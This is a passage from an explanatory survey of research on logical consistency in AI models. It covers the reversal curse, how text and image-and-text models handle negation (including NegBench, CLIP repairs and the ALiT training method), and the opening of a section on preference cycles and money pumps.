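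Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation inside models that had overcome the curse. They used four benchmarks:

- **Simple Reversal** has 1,000 abstract entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data held back the reverse of 200 facts.
- **Nonsense Entities** has 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- **Fictional Celebrity** uses the invented people from the original reversal-curse experiments.
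- **Semantic Structure** arranges 110 categories with made-up names in a hierarchy, in the way that dogs are a type of mammal.

The researchers compared standard next-token training, which scored near zero, with two kinds of masked training. One was BERT-style masking, in which the model sees the words on both sides of each blank. The other kept an autoregressive model but placed a masked copy of each sentence before the complete one, so the model could use B from the copy when predicting A. The two methods also used different models. The researchers trained from scratch for Simple Reversal, but otherwise used BERT-Large for the first method and the larger Gemma-3 4B for the second.

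| Benchmark | BERT-style masking | Masked copy, then full sentence | Either method, never masking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that seeing A in every example is not enough if the model is never trained to predict it. The same is true in the forward direction. When BERT-style training never masked B, the model scored 0% at completing "A is" with B, even though B was visible in every training example. Training the model to predict A was not always sufficient either. On Simple Reversal, BERT-style training worked reliably only when it masked both A and B at different times.

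The researchers then compared the model's internal activations just before it answered. If both directions drew on one fact, these should be more similar for a fact and its reverse than for two unrelated facts, but they were far apart in both kinds of model. A general operation might still link a fact to its reverse, and the step between them would then look similar for every fact. However, a linear classifier could not recognise such a step. It could not distinguish it from a step to an unrelated fact in the masked-copy models, and it confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity in the BERT-style models.

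Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two entries. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The model's internal numbers should differ somewhat even if both answers come from a single entry, because it is about to output B in one case and A in the other. A linear test could also miss a more complicated link, as the researchers acknowledge. The models had at least learned more than an association between A and B, since they never answered A when a prompt put B in A's place without changing the relation.

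The best evidence for a general rule comes from *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They trained small autoregressive models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the data never stated who anyone's father or mother was, although this followed from statements about sons and daughters. The results depended on weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training. With little weight decay, every model failed on the missing facts. With more, some models answered almost all of them correctly, while others with the same setting still failed. The identity bridge's accuracy also varies with weight decay, from 12% to 55%.

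Kim and colleagues found that, in the successful models, one matrix per relation could score whether two people stood in that relation. If s and o are the embeddings of two people and M is the matrix for "husband", the score is sᵀMo. This equals oᵀMᵀs, so flipping M across its diagonal should give the matrix for "wife". It did so with high accuracy in the successful models but not in the others. A model with this structure does not need to store the reverse fact separately.

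### Changing a fact in one direction

Editing a model provides a more direct test. If both directions depend on one fact, changing the answer in one direction should change it in the other. Kim and colleagues taught each model a new husband for a given woman by fine-tuning part of a single layer, trying each of the 12 layers in turn. The successful models usually also changed their answers about the new husband's wife and the children's father, whereas the others almost never did. Across models, the strength of the matrix structure closely tracked how well edits carried over (R² = 0.939). However, these models had learned only tidy family relations, and the researchers do not claim that large pre-trained models have the same structure.

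*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that forward edits to LLaDA and Dream succeeded about 95% of the time on the edited prompt but barely changed scores on reverse questions, which went from 22.4% to 22.5% for LLaDA and from 20.3% to 20.1% for Dream. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised these scores to 42% for LLaDA and 73% for Dream. Covering several variants of each statement raised them further, to 63% and 84%.

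The same study traces this to how the models look up facts. The first layer blends the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible, and the next few layers retrieve the fact from that blend. What they retrieve depends on the entity, the wording and the direction, which would also explain why LLaDA did so badly when He and colleagues merely reworded a question. The two directions may not be fully independent, since forward edits raised scores by 8 and 14 points on a test of judgements about the reversed fact. The editing method is also designed to write a narrow association, so it might miss a shared representation elsewhere in the network.

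Such an edit could show what a model learns from the identity bridge. A researcher could change Alice's husband from Bob to Carl and ask who Carl's wife is. Another test would add new couples with only the forward fact. The model should reverse these facts too if it had learned a rule, but would fail if it had built a separate entry for each couple. Ma and colleagues gave every couple its own identity sentences, so their 50% result could reflect either a rule or separate entries.

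A model can satisfy a behavioural invariant without having a single representation that guarantees it. For example, a model that stores Alice's marriage to Bob as two entries, one for each spouse, passes the reversal check as long as the entries match. If only one entry is edited, the model can name Carl as Alice's husband and still name Alice as Bob's wife.

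## Negated questions put to text models

Adding "not" to a question should change the answer, but with early language models it often made no difference. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT and similar models sentences with a blank to fill. BERT's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, compared the probabilities BERT gave to a true and a false ending. BERT rated "bird" more probable than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". It got every affirmative sentence of this kind right and every negated one wrong. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. When they fine-tuned BERT to label invented sentences as true or false, it handled negation perfectly.

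Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) scored how strongly models favoured wrong endings for sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". The error score was 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, did slightly worse, at 0.195. But it was much better at judging whether one sentence followed from another when negation was involved, and accuracy on one test of this rose from 27% to 64%. ChatGPT did well in a small trial, and Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

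### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

Recent models still give the same answer to some questions and their negations. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and asked a model each question separately. The invariant is that the two answers must differ.

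A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negation must be wrong on one of them, because Madrid either is the capital of Spain or is not. Yoon and colleagues used reference answers only to select the questions that a model had answered correctly, so any repeated answer had to be a mistake on the negated version.

The questions come from six existing benchmarks. Two cover facts about the real world, two require reasoning from documents about fictional people, and two ask about images, as in "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" A program negated each question in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then rejected pairs in which the negated question was ungrammatical, was ambiguous, or did not negate the whole of the original question. This left 105,048 of the 126,756 examples, about half of them reserved for testing.

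Yoon and colleagues computed three metrics in sequence:

- **Original accuracy** is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Answer change rate** is the share of those correct cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
- **Category preservation rate** is the share of the changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city.

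The table shows averages across the benchmarks, with the answer change rate converted into its opposite, the share of answers repeated.

| Model | Original questions correct | Correct answers repeated under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
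| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models less often gave the same answer to a question and its negation, the reverse of the trend that Truong and colleagues found. Images did not make the task harder for the six models that accept them. Five changed their answers more often on image questions than on text questions, and the sixth did equally well on both.

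GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers matched, including when the answers were its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts on Gemma's answers and agreed with 98% of those on repetition. This suggests the judging was sound, but it doesn't rule out bias in the model's verdicts on its own answers.

A changed answer proves much less than a repeated one. Any city other than Madrid passes, and the category metric by design does not measure whether the new answer is correct. If a footballer is also a coach, a model could pass both checks and still be wrong by naming one occupation when asked what he does and the other when asked what he does not do.

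### How the answer changes

Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, in cases where negation had succeeded. They ran a model on both versions of a question and copied selected internal numbers from one run into the other. If copying numbers from the ordinary question's run into the negated question's run brings back the answer "Madrid", the component they came from helps change the answer when the question is negated.

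The effect of "not" travels mostly through the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of", to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. There it shifts the model's activations in a similar direction for all kinds of question. Subtracting the average shift at a chosen layer raised the share of cases in which Gemma 3-12B returned to its original answer from 5% to 42%. The same method raised the share from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B and made no difference in Llama 3.1-8B at the layer chosen.

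Later layers turn this shift into a new answer. Two kinds of component are involved: attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons, which are individual units in the blocks between the attention layers. Yoon and colleagues describe three changes:

- Some attention heads normally draw on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". Under negation they pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the original answer.
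- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of". They support cities in general without favouring a particular one, which keeps the answer in the right category.
- Certain neurons favour particular candidates within the category, such as "Paris".

When the researchers tested this account by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the ordinary question, the original answer returned in 56% of cases. However, the neurons do more than promote an alternative. Doubling the change that negation caused in them typically made the original answer almost 4,000 times less likely, but it also made the alternative about three times less likely. In that test, the alternative rose relative to the original answer mainly because the original became so much less likely.

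The neurons tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was. If they favour "Paris", the model can correctly name a city that is not the capital of Spain, but will be wrong when the question is about France. Models did repeat the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer under negation, in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare.

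According to some psychological accounts, people first understand a statement without the negation, then use that meaning to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues found no such step in the models. The models' mechanism for handling negation weakens one answer and strengthens others, but the strongest answer may still be the one the question rules out.

### Why confident answers are harder to suppress

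Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its answer to a question, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. For example, a model that is sure of the capital of Spain would be more likely to name Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital, though one might expect it to avoid that answer especially well.

To see why this could happen, suppose "Madrid" scores 4 points more than "Paris" on the ordinary question, and negation shifts the difference by 6 points in favour of "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 2, so the model answers "Paris". If "Madrid" had started 9 points ahead, the same shift would leave it 3 points ahead, and the model would answer "Madrid" again.

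The internal measurements partly fit this explanation. In Gemma 3-12B, one retrieval head cut its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% when negation succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. In a set of failed cases, the researchers artificially strengthened the changes they had identified. The model still repeated its answer in 58% of these cases, so a correction that is too weak explains many failures but perhaps not most. The researchers found no evidence in any of the four models that the retrieval heads had supported the original answer more strongly in the failed cases. Confidence is clearly linked to repetition, but these tests don't establish why.

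Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, blame a competing mechanism instead. They gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the scores of two possible endings. The models chose correctly 92–97% of the time without the negation but only 45–58% of the time with it. Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs, but often not far enough to change the answer. This resembles the result for the model in the study by Villuri and colleagues that ranked a statement and its negation correctly but answered yes to both.

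Zhou and colleagues traced the failures to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", despite the "not". Switching off that attention from a chosen layer onward raised accuracy on negated sentences to 64–69%, although they used the same sentences to choose the best layer. They also found that models both suppress the negated concept and construct an opposite. After "not gas", for example, the middle layers promote "solid". They found signs of a constructed opposite in more than 80% of examples, and signs of suppression in just over 30%.

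Both explanations can be true. A correction can fail because it is weak, because something else counteracts it, or for both reasons. In any of these cases, repeating "Madrid" does not show that a model ignored "not".

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the change in scores that negation already causes and enlarges it:

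target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score).

With β = 1, the target scores are the ones the model already gives. ALiT uses the smallest β, up to a cap of 20, at which some other answer beats the original by as much as the original had led. In the example above, a 4-point lead requires −4 + 6β = 4, so β is about 1.3. A 9-point lead requires −9 + 6β = 9, so β = 3. The model is then trained to match the target scores for the first token of its answer, and penalized for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

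The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on one of the factual benchmarks. On new questions from that benchmark, the answer change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, and on the other five benchmarks it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

They also tried three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a substitute answer taken from another question of the same type. Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer the substitute to the original answer, while unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original. The table gives results on the benchmark used for training. Diversity is the share of answers within a category that differ from the category's most common answer.

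| Training method | Answers changed | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |

Direct preference optimisation scored best on answer change, but more than half of its new answers were the wrong kind of thing. Supervised fine-tuning passes both checks by giving almost the same answer every time. A model that said "Paris" whenever it was asked for a city that is not a given country's capital would be right for every country except France. This strategy fails when the repeated answer is also the original answer. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the answer change rate from 34% to 19%, while ALiT raised it to 40%. (ALiT's rates in this breakdown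 are below its overall scores whether or not the repeated answer matches the original, so the averages must be calculated differently.) Training against a consistency check can therefore teach a model an easy way to pass it.

### Does odd wording explain the failures?

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. Almost any answer would be correct, so a helpful assistant might reasonably assume the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues did not screen for this, and they told GPT-5.6 Luna to accept unusual questions as long as they were grammatical. Some retained questions are very strange, such as "What is never the capital of India?", where "never" also suggests time.

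Wording mattered for BERT. Ettinger also tested it on some more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as possible endings. The larger version of BERT favoured the true ending in all the natural negated sentences, but never in less natural ones such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". The set had only 16 items, so the results are rough, but the contrast is large. People show a similar lapse in their immediate reactions. In an earlier study that Ettinger drew on, a brain response about 0.4 seconds after a word suggested that people also found "bird" a better fit than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

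The wording of a negated question also affects how current models answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They intended "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that" to mean the same thing, but accuracy differed between the two by up to 64 percentage points. "Is it not correct that" can sound as if it invites a yes, so the literal reading is not the only sensible one.

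Many of the models in that study also tended to answer yes, or to answer no, whatever the question was. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes or on those whose right answer was no, whichever was lower. A model that always says yes scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance. Because this bias also appeared in questions without negation, a wrong answer to a negated question may have little to do with the negation.

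Odd wording is unlikely to explain all of these failures, however. "An animal that cannot fly is a ___" is a fairly ordinary phrase, yet some models in the study by Zhou and colleagues completed it with "bird". If a model processed "not" as a typing error, there would also be no obvious reason for it to repeat the original answer more often when that answer was also the alternative it ranked highest. The link with confidence is weaker evidence, because a mistaken "not" is more plausible in a question about a famous fact. ALiT's success is consistent with either explanation, since the training might have strengthened a weak mechanism or taught the model to take strange questions literally. A better test would use the same facts in requests that people might actually make, such as "Name a Spanish city that isn't the capital".

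### Moral proposals and prohibitions

Negation is more natural in questions about what someone should or should not do. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second proposal as endorsement of the robbery.

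By that count, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". The rate was 100% for a more complicated wording, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Hasan and colleagues cite the 77% and 100% figures as rates at which models endorse prohibited actions.

The raw answers suggest a less alarming explanation, which is that the models mostly disagreed with whatever they read. A 77% endorsement rate for "should not" means that they agreed with 23% of those proposals, almost the same as the 24% for "should". If every model took a side, its rates of agreement with the two proposals should add up to 100%, as the probabilities of an event and its negation should. For the small models they added up to about 46%. The eight US commercial models were close to consistent on average, at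 92%, but not on every dilemma. In the robbery case they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2% of the time.

A model can reject both proposals without strictly contradicting itself, because an action can be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun had two people code 198 responses to see whether the models held this view, and only one response expressed it. The coding also showed that 39 of 102 responses originally counted as endorsements were not endorsements, and in 25 of those the model's written reasoning opposed the action. Based on the human codes, the estimated rate of real endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The instability is real, but the 77% and 100% figures are upper limits, and much of the apparent support for robbery came from how the responses were scored.

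Removing randomness from the models' answers did not make them more stable, but reasoning seemed to help. Across the study's four wordings, Grok-4.1's endorsement rate varied by 47 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 with it.

None of this directly tests whether models obey prohibitions. Elkins and Chun asked models to judge proposals about other people, and they call any extension to instructions an untested hypothesis. They chose dilemmas with no obvious right answer, whereas a rule such as "do not share customer data" usually has a definite meaning. A researcher could test whether the "not" makes models follow such rules less reliably by counting how often a model breaks that rule and how often it breaks "keep customer data private".

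## Negated descriptions in image-and-text models

Many image search systems rely on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP often mishandles negation. In an example from *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a search for "a kitchen with no toaster" may favour images that contain a toaster.

### How CLIP matches captions to images

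CLIP contains one network for images and one for text, and each produces a single embedding. If u is the embedding of an image and v the embedding of a caption, the score is their cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The score depends only on the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training on large batches of captioned images raises each image's score with its own caption and lowers its scores with the other captions in the batch. A search engine can then compute embeddings for all its images in advance and return those that score highest with a query.

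Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for kitchens, toasters and negation. A photograph of a kitchen with a toaster would be (1, 1, 0), and one without a toaster would be (1, 0, 0). The third number is zero in both because nothing in a photograph corresponds to the word "no". If the text network mainly encodes which things a caption mentions, it might turn "a kitchen with no toaster" into (1, 1, 0.2). The photograph with the toaster then scores 0.99 against this caption, and the one without scores 0.70. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, but CLIP makes the same kind of mistake.

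CLIP does not produce statements, so the negation invariant applies to its rankings. The images that best match "a kitchen with a toaster" should not also best match "a kitchen with no toaster". A tester could check for overlap between the two searches without knowing what any image contains, but the main benchmarks use labelled images, so they can also measure accuracy.

### NegBench

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples in 18 variations of two tasks, covering photographs, videos and chest X-rays. To build it, they looked for things that were absent from an image but often appear alongside what it shows, then used a language model to write natural-sounding captions that mention the absence.

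In the retrieval task, a model must find the image that matches a caption such as "A person is cooking but not eating". CLIP ranked the right photograph among its top five for 54.8% of the original captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and for 48.0% of the negated versions. Losses were larger on computer-generated image pairs that differed in a single object, where NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order and sentence structure, lost 23 percentage points.

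In the multiple-choice task, the model picks which of four captions describes an image. A caption can be affirmative ("This image includes A"), negative ("This image does not include B"), or a combination of both. Making the model larger did not reliably help. A CLIP model with 632 million parameters did slightly better than one with 86 million on two of the datasets and worse on two others.

In the medical tests, the researchers first asked two specialised models whether an X-ray showed lung opacity or a different condition, then whether or not it showed lung opacity. Accuracy fell by 24.6 points for BioMedCLIP and by 33.2 points for CONCH. Negation may not explain the whole drop, since the second question also requires the model to recognise when the condition is absent.

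The retrieval results are a poor measure of whether a model handles negation correctly. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that many photographs may fit a caption such as "a clean kitchen with no person in sight", but the benchmark counts only one as correct. They had another model inspect CLIP's top result for each negated caption. The image matched the rest of the caption for 47.2% of captions, and for 40.3% of captions it also lacked the excluded object. So about 15% of the images that matched the rest of the caption contained the object it excluded.

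A model can also do well at retrieval by ignoring the denial. When Pokhrel and colleagues deleted the denied part of each caption, CLIP ranked the right photograph first 29.4% of the time, up from 25.0% with it included and close to the 30.4% for the original captions. The shortened captions don't specify what to exclude, so most of the loss on this test comes from the distracting extra words.

### How a score can fall below chance

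The multiple-choice task gives a clearer picture. Pokhrel and colleagues broke down CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions by the type of caption that was correct:

| Correct caption | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | 69.1% |
| Mixed | 39.3% |
| Purely negative | 6.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%. To score much lower, a model has to use the image in a way that leads it to the wrong answer. For example, one photograph showed a tennis racket and no car. The correct caption was "A car is not included in this image", but CLIP selected "No tennis racket is present in this image". CLIP detected the racket and matched the photograph to the caption that mentioned it.

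A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, CLIP's accuracy on purely negative captions rose from 6.8% to 17.6%, while its accuracy on affirmative captions fell from 69.1% to 19.2%. Since the correct photograph made CLIP less accurate on negative captions, the model has much of the information it needs, which is why some repairs work without retraining it.

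### Scarce examples or a limited format

One explanation is that CLIP's training data contained very few negated captions, since people usually describe what a photograph shows. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain negation. Sammani and colleagues add that a training batch rarely includes both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model can therefore match images to captions using only the captions' content words.

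Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million negated captions using the ordinary training objective. This shrank the retrieval gap between original and negated captions from 6.8 points to 0.7 but did not improve multiple-choice accuracy. That accuracy rose substantially only when they also trained the model to choose between a correct caption and three similar but false ones. This suggests that the lack of similar but false captions to compare against matters more than the small number of negated captions.

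The other explanation is that one embedding per caption is too simple. According to Sammani and colleagues, a single embedding cannot reliably handle basic matching, object attributes, spatial relationships and negation at once. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) similarly argues that, since the problem persists after training on negated captions, it lies in how these models define and compare the relationship between image and text.

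However, a single embedding can express a simple denial. If the text network in the three-number example had produced (1, −0.5, 0), the kitchen with the toaster would score 0.32 and the one without would score 0.89. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a text-only model, which also produces one embedding per sentence, clearly separated affirmative captions from negated ones. A richer format may help with complicated captions, but it did not fix plain denial in the results that Pokhrel and colleagues compiled. A method that compares the caption with patches of the image scored 68.0% on mixed captions but only 6.6% on purely negative ones.

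Sammani and colleagues looked for a direction in CLIP's text network that corresponds to negation. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones using the network's activations. In all three CLIP models they tested, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer. This fits with *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer and colleagues, 2024), which located parts of the text network that process negation.

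The text network therefore does not discard the word "no". But a classifier could reach 99% just by detecting negation words, without knowing what the caption denies. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP's final embeddings of affirmative and negated captions overlapped when plotted in two dimensions. Most likely, negation is clearly detectable inside the network but moves the final embedding too little to change the ranking, like the weak corrections that Yoon and colleagues found in some text models.

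### Repairs and their limits

Pokhrel and colleagues compared several repairs on the COCO multiple-choice questions, using published results for the fine-tuned models. The last two rows give results for versions of their own method, which splits captions into affirmed and denied parts.

| Method | Affirmative | Mixed | Purely negative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% | 39.3% |
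| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's training data | 73.1% | 54.7% | 33.2% | 54.2% |
| CoN-CLIP, fine-tuned on other negated captions | 15.6% | 25.3% | 32.9% | 24.4% |
| Splitting, each option scored separately | 76.8% | 65.8% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Splitting, options scored together | 76.6% | 75.5% | 84.5% | 78.7% |

The reported gain from fine-tuning on NegBench's training data varies. One version of the paper by Alhamoud and colleagues gives about 40 percentage points, based on NegCLIP's rise from 10.2% to 51.0%, while the conference abstract gives 28%. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting score, since Pokhrel and colleagues list NegCLIP at 26.8% before this training and 56.5% after it. For ordinary CLIP, their figures imply a gain of only 15 points. They also put the original CLIP's overall score well above chance, whereas the version with the 40-point gain puts it at 16.3%.

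Fine-tuning also involves a trade-off. In tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, CLIP answered 61.0% of the COCO questions correctly when all the weight was on the multiple-choice objective, but its top five results included the right photograph for only 33.9% of ordinary captions. With all the weight on the usual objective, the figures were 14.7% and 58.5%.

Xiao and colleagues report a more serious failure in CoN-CLIP, which had learned to give all negated captions nearly the same embedding, whatever they denied. It scored 99.7% on a test similar to its training data but 25.7% on the COCO questions. For "a kitchen with no fridge", it returned pictures of a toilet. Such a model would pass a check that only required "a dog" and "no dog" to have different embeddings.

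**Steering.** Sammani and colleagues left CLIP's parameters unchanged and pushed its internal numbers towards negation while it processed a query. If h is the list of internal numbers at a layer and w is the negation direction, scaled to length 1, the new values are

(1 − α)h + α|h|w.

The steering strength was set to α = 0.13 because stronger steering distorted the rest of the caption's meaning. Three models judged the results on 900 short queries. By the largest judge's scores, steering raised the share of top results that fitted the whole query from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for the fine-tuned CLIP from NegBench. The two smaller judges scored the fine-tuned model slightly higher, so steering roughly matched it while using 4,000 captions instead of millions.

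Steering also did better on unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper. With steering, the top result was correct for 80% of these queries, compared with 60% for the original CLIP and 50% for the fine-tuned model. But there were only ten queries, so the apparent harm from fine-tuning is a difference of one query.

Pokhrel and colleagues handle negation by giving CLIP only descriptions of things that might be present, rather than teaching it what "no" means. A small text model splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". CLIP scores the image against "a kitchen", and the method then lowers the score if there is strong evidence of a toaster.

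A caption such as "no car" has no affirmative part to match, so the method measures the evidence e that the image contains a car and scores the caption 2c − e. The reference level c is the evidence at which a car is as likely to be present as absent, about 0.27 for OpenAI's CLIP. If the evidence is 0.31 for a tennis racket and 0.20 for a car, "no tennis racket" scores 0.23 and the correct caption, "no car", scores 0.34.

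The version that compares the evidence for all the objects mentioned in the four options has the best results in the table, but its average hides some weaknesses. Without an image, it chose the correct caption in 50% of the questions with a purely negative answer and in none of those with an affirmative answer. Its score of 84.5% therefore partly reflects a preference for negative captions, although the real images clearly add information. Accuracy also fell from 78.7% to 60.0% when the researchers replaced one wrong option with a caption such as "a dog but not a cat" for an image showing both. The affirmative part of such a caption is true, and the penalty for wrongly denying the cat is often too small to offset it.

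The evidence also covers only whether objects are present, so it does not help with a phrase like "a skier not looking at the camera". The researchers tested a variant on 440 phrases that included denied actions, attributes and relations, each with two image regions to choose from. The variant's accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 58.0% for CLIP, a difference that could be due to chance. On denied attributes, the variant scored 44.8%, compared with 56.9% for CLIP. A low score for an object also does not prove that it is absent, because it may be small or hidden.

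Xiao and colleagues use a related method that subtracts an image's similarity to the denied concept from its ordinary score. The method scored 34.5% on the COCO questions, better than CoN-CLIP but far below the splitting method.

### Models that include a language model

LLaVA is a chatbot that passes the output of a CLIP image network to a language model. It did much better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, even though its image network comes from a CLIP model that fails the same test. This suggests that much of CLIP's difficulty comes from how it processes text and compares it with images, rather than from how it processes images. But LLaVA has to process the image and the possible captions together, so it is impractical for searching millions of photographs.

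Image-and-text models still have trouble with negated questions. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two possible answers, one right for the original and the other for the negated version, so a model that handles negation correctly should switch answers.

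Across 20 models, accuracy was on average 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. If it had ignored every "not", it would have scored about 8%, because it would have kept choosing the answer to the original question. It would be expected to score 72.7% if it took the negation into account about 77% of the time. The researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves and got 89% right. Most of their mistakes came from a lack of specialist knowledge, so the strange wording does not explain the models' results.

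Zhang and colleagues found that, in some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose as models got larger. As long as a model ignores "not", getting better at the original questions makes it worse at the negated ones. Its accuracy on negated questions recovers only once it starts to process negation.

Much smaller models now do about as well as Qwen2-VL-72B. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 73.2% on NegVQA and Qwen3VL-8B scored 70.6%. Cai and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without words such as "not", "no" or "without". GPT-4o, the only large commercial model they tested, scored 56.6% on these. The study does not show how today's strongest models would do, though images did not make negation harder for the newer models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

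Cai and colleagues tried to improve the results through prompting alone. For each type of negated question, they gave the model a few examples and had it generate a one-sentence strategy to use. This raised InternVL3-8B's score on NegVQA from 65.1% to 79.1%, and the other models improved too. One strategy was to "choose the option that represents the incorrect or less accurate number". That works well when there are only two options and the wrong answer to the original question is always the right answer to the negated one, so some of the gain may come from learning how the test works.

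A less reliable method was a fixed instruction to remove the negation, answer the resulting question and then choose the other option. Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have done the first two steps but skipped the third.

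## Circular preferences in model choices and judgements

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a preference cycle. None of the three drinks is the best choice, because the person always likes one of the others more.

Three options form three pairs, which gives 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of these match a ranking and two are cycles, so coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

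### The money pump

A trader can exploit circular preferences. Suppose the person above starts with juice and will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one they prefer. They pay to swap the juice for coffee, the coffee for tea, and the tea for juice. They now have juice again but are 30 cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

Economists use the same idea to measure how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of a shopper who buys three baskets of goods at three different sets of prices:

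| Basket bought | Price paid | Cheaper basket passed over | Its price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

Each purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the basket they bought to the cheaper one, and the three preferences form a cycle. A trader could buy the cheaper baskets for 28 and sell them to the shopper for 35. The gain of 7 can measure the size of the violation, much like the betting profit that Paleka and colleagues use for probabilities.

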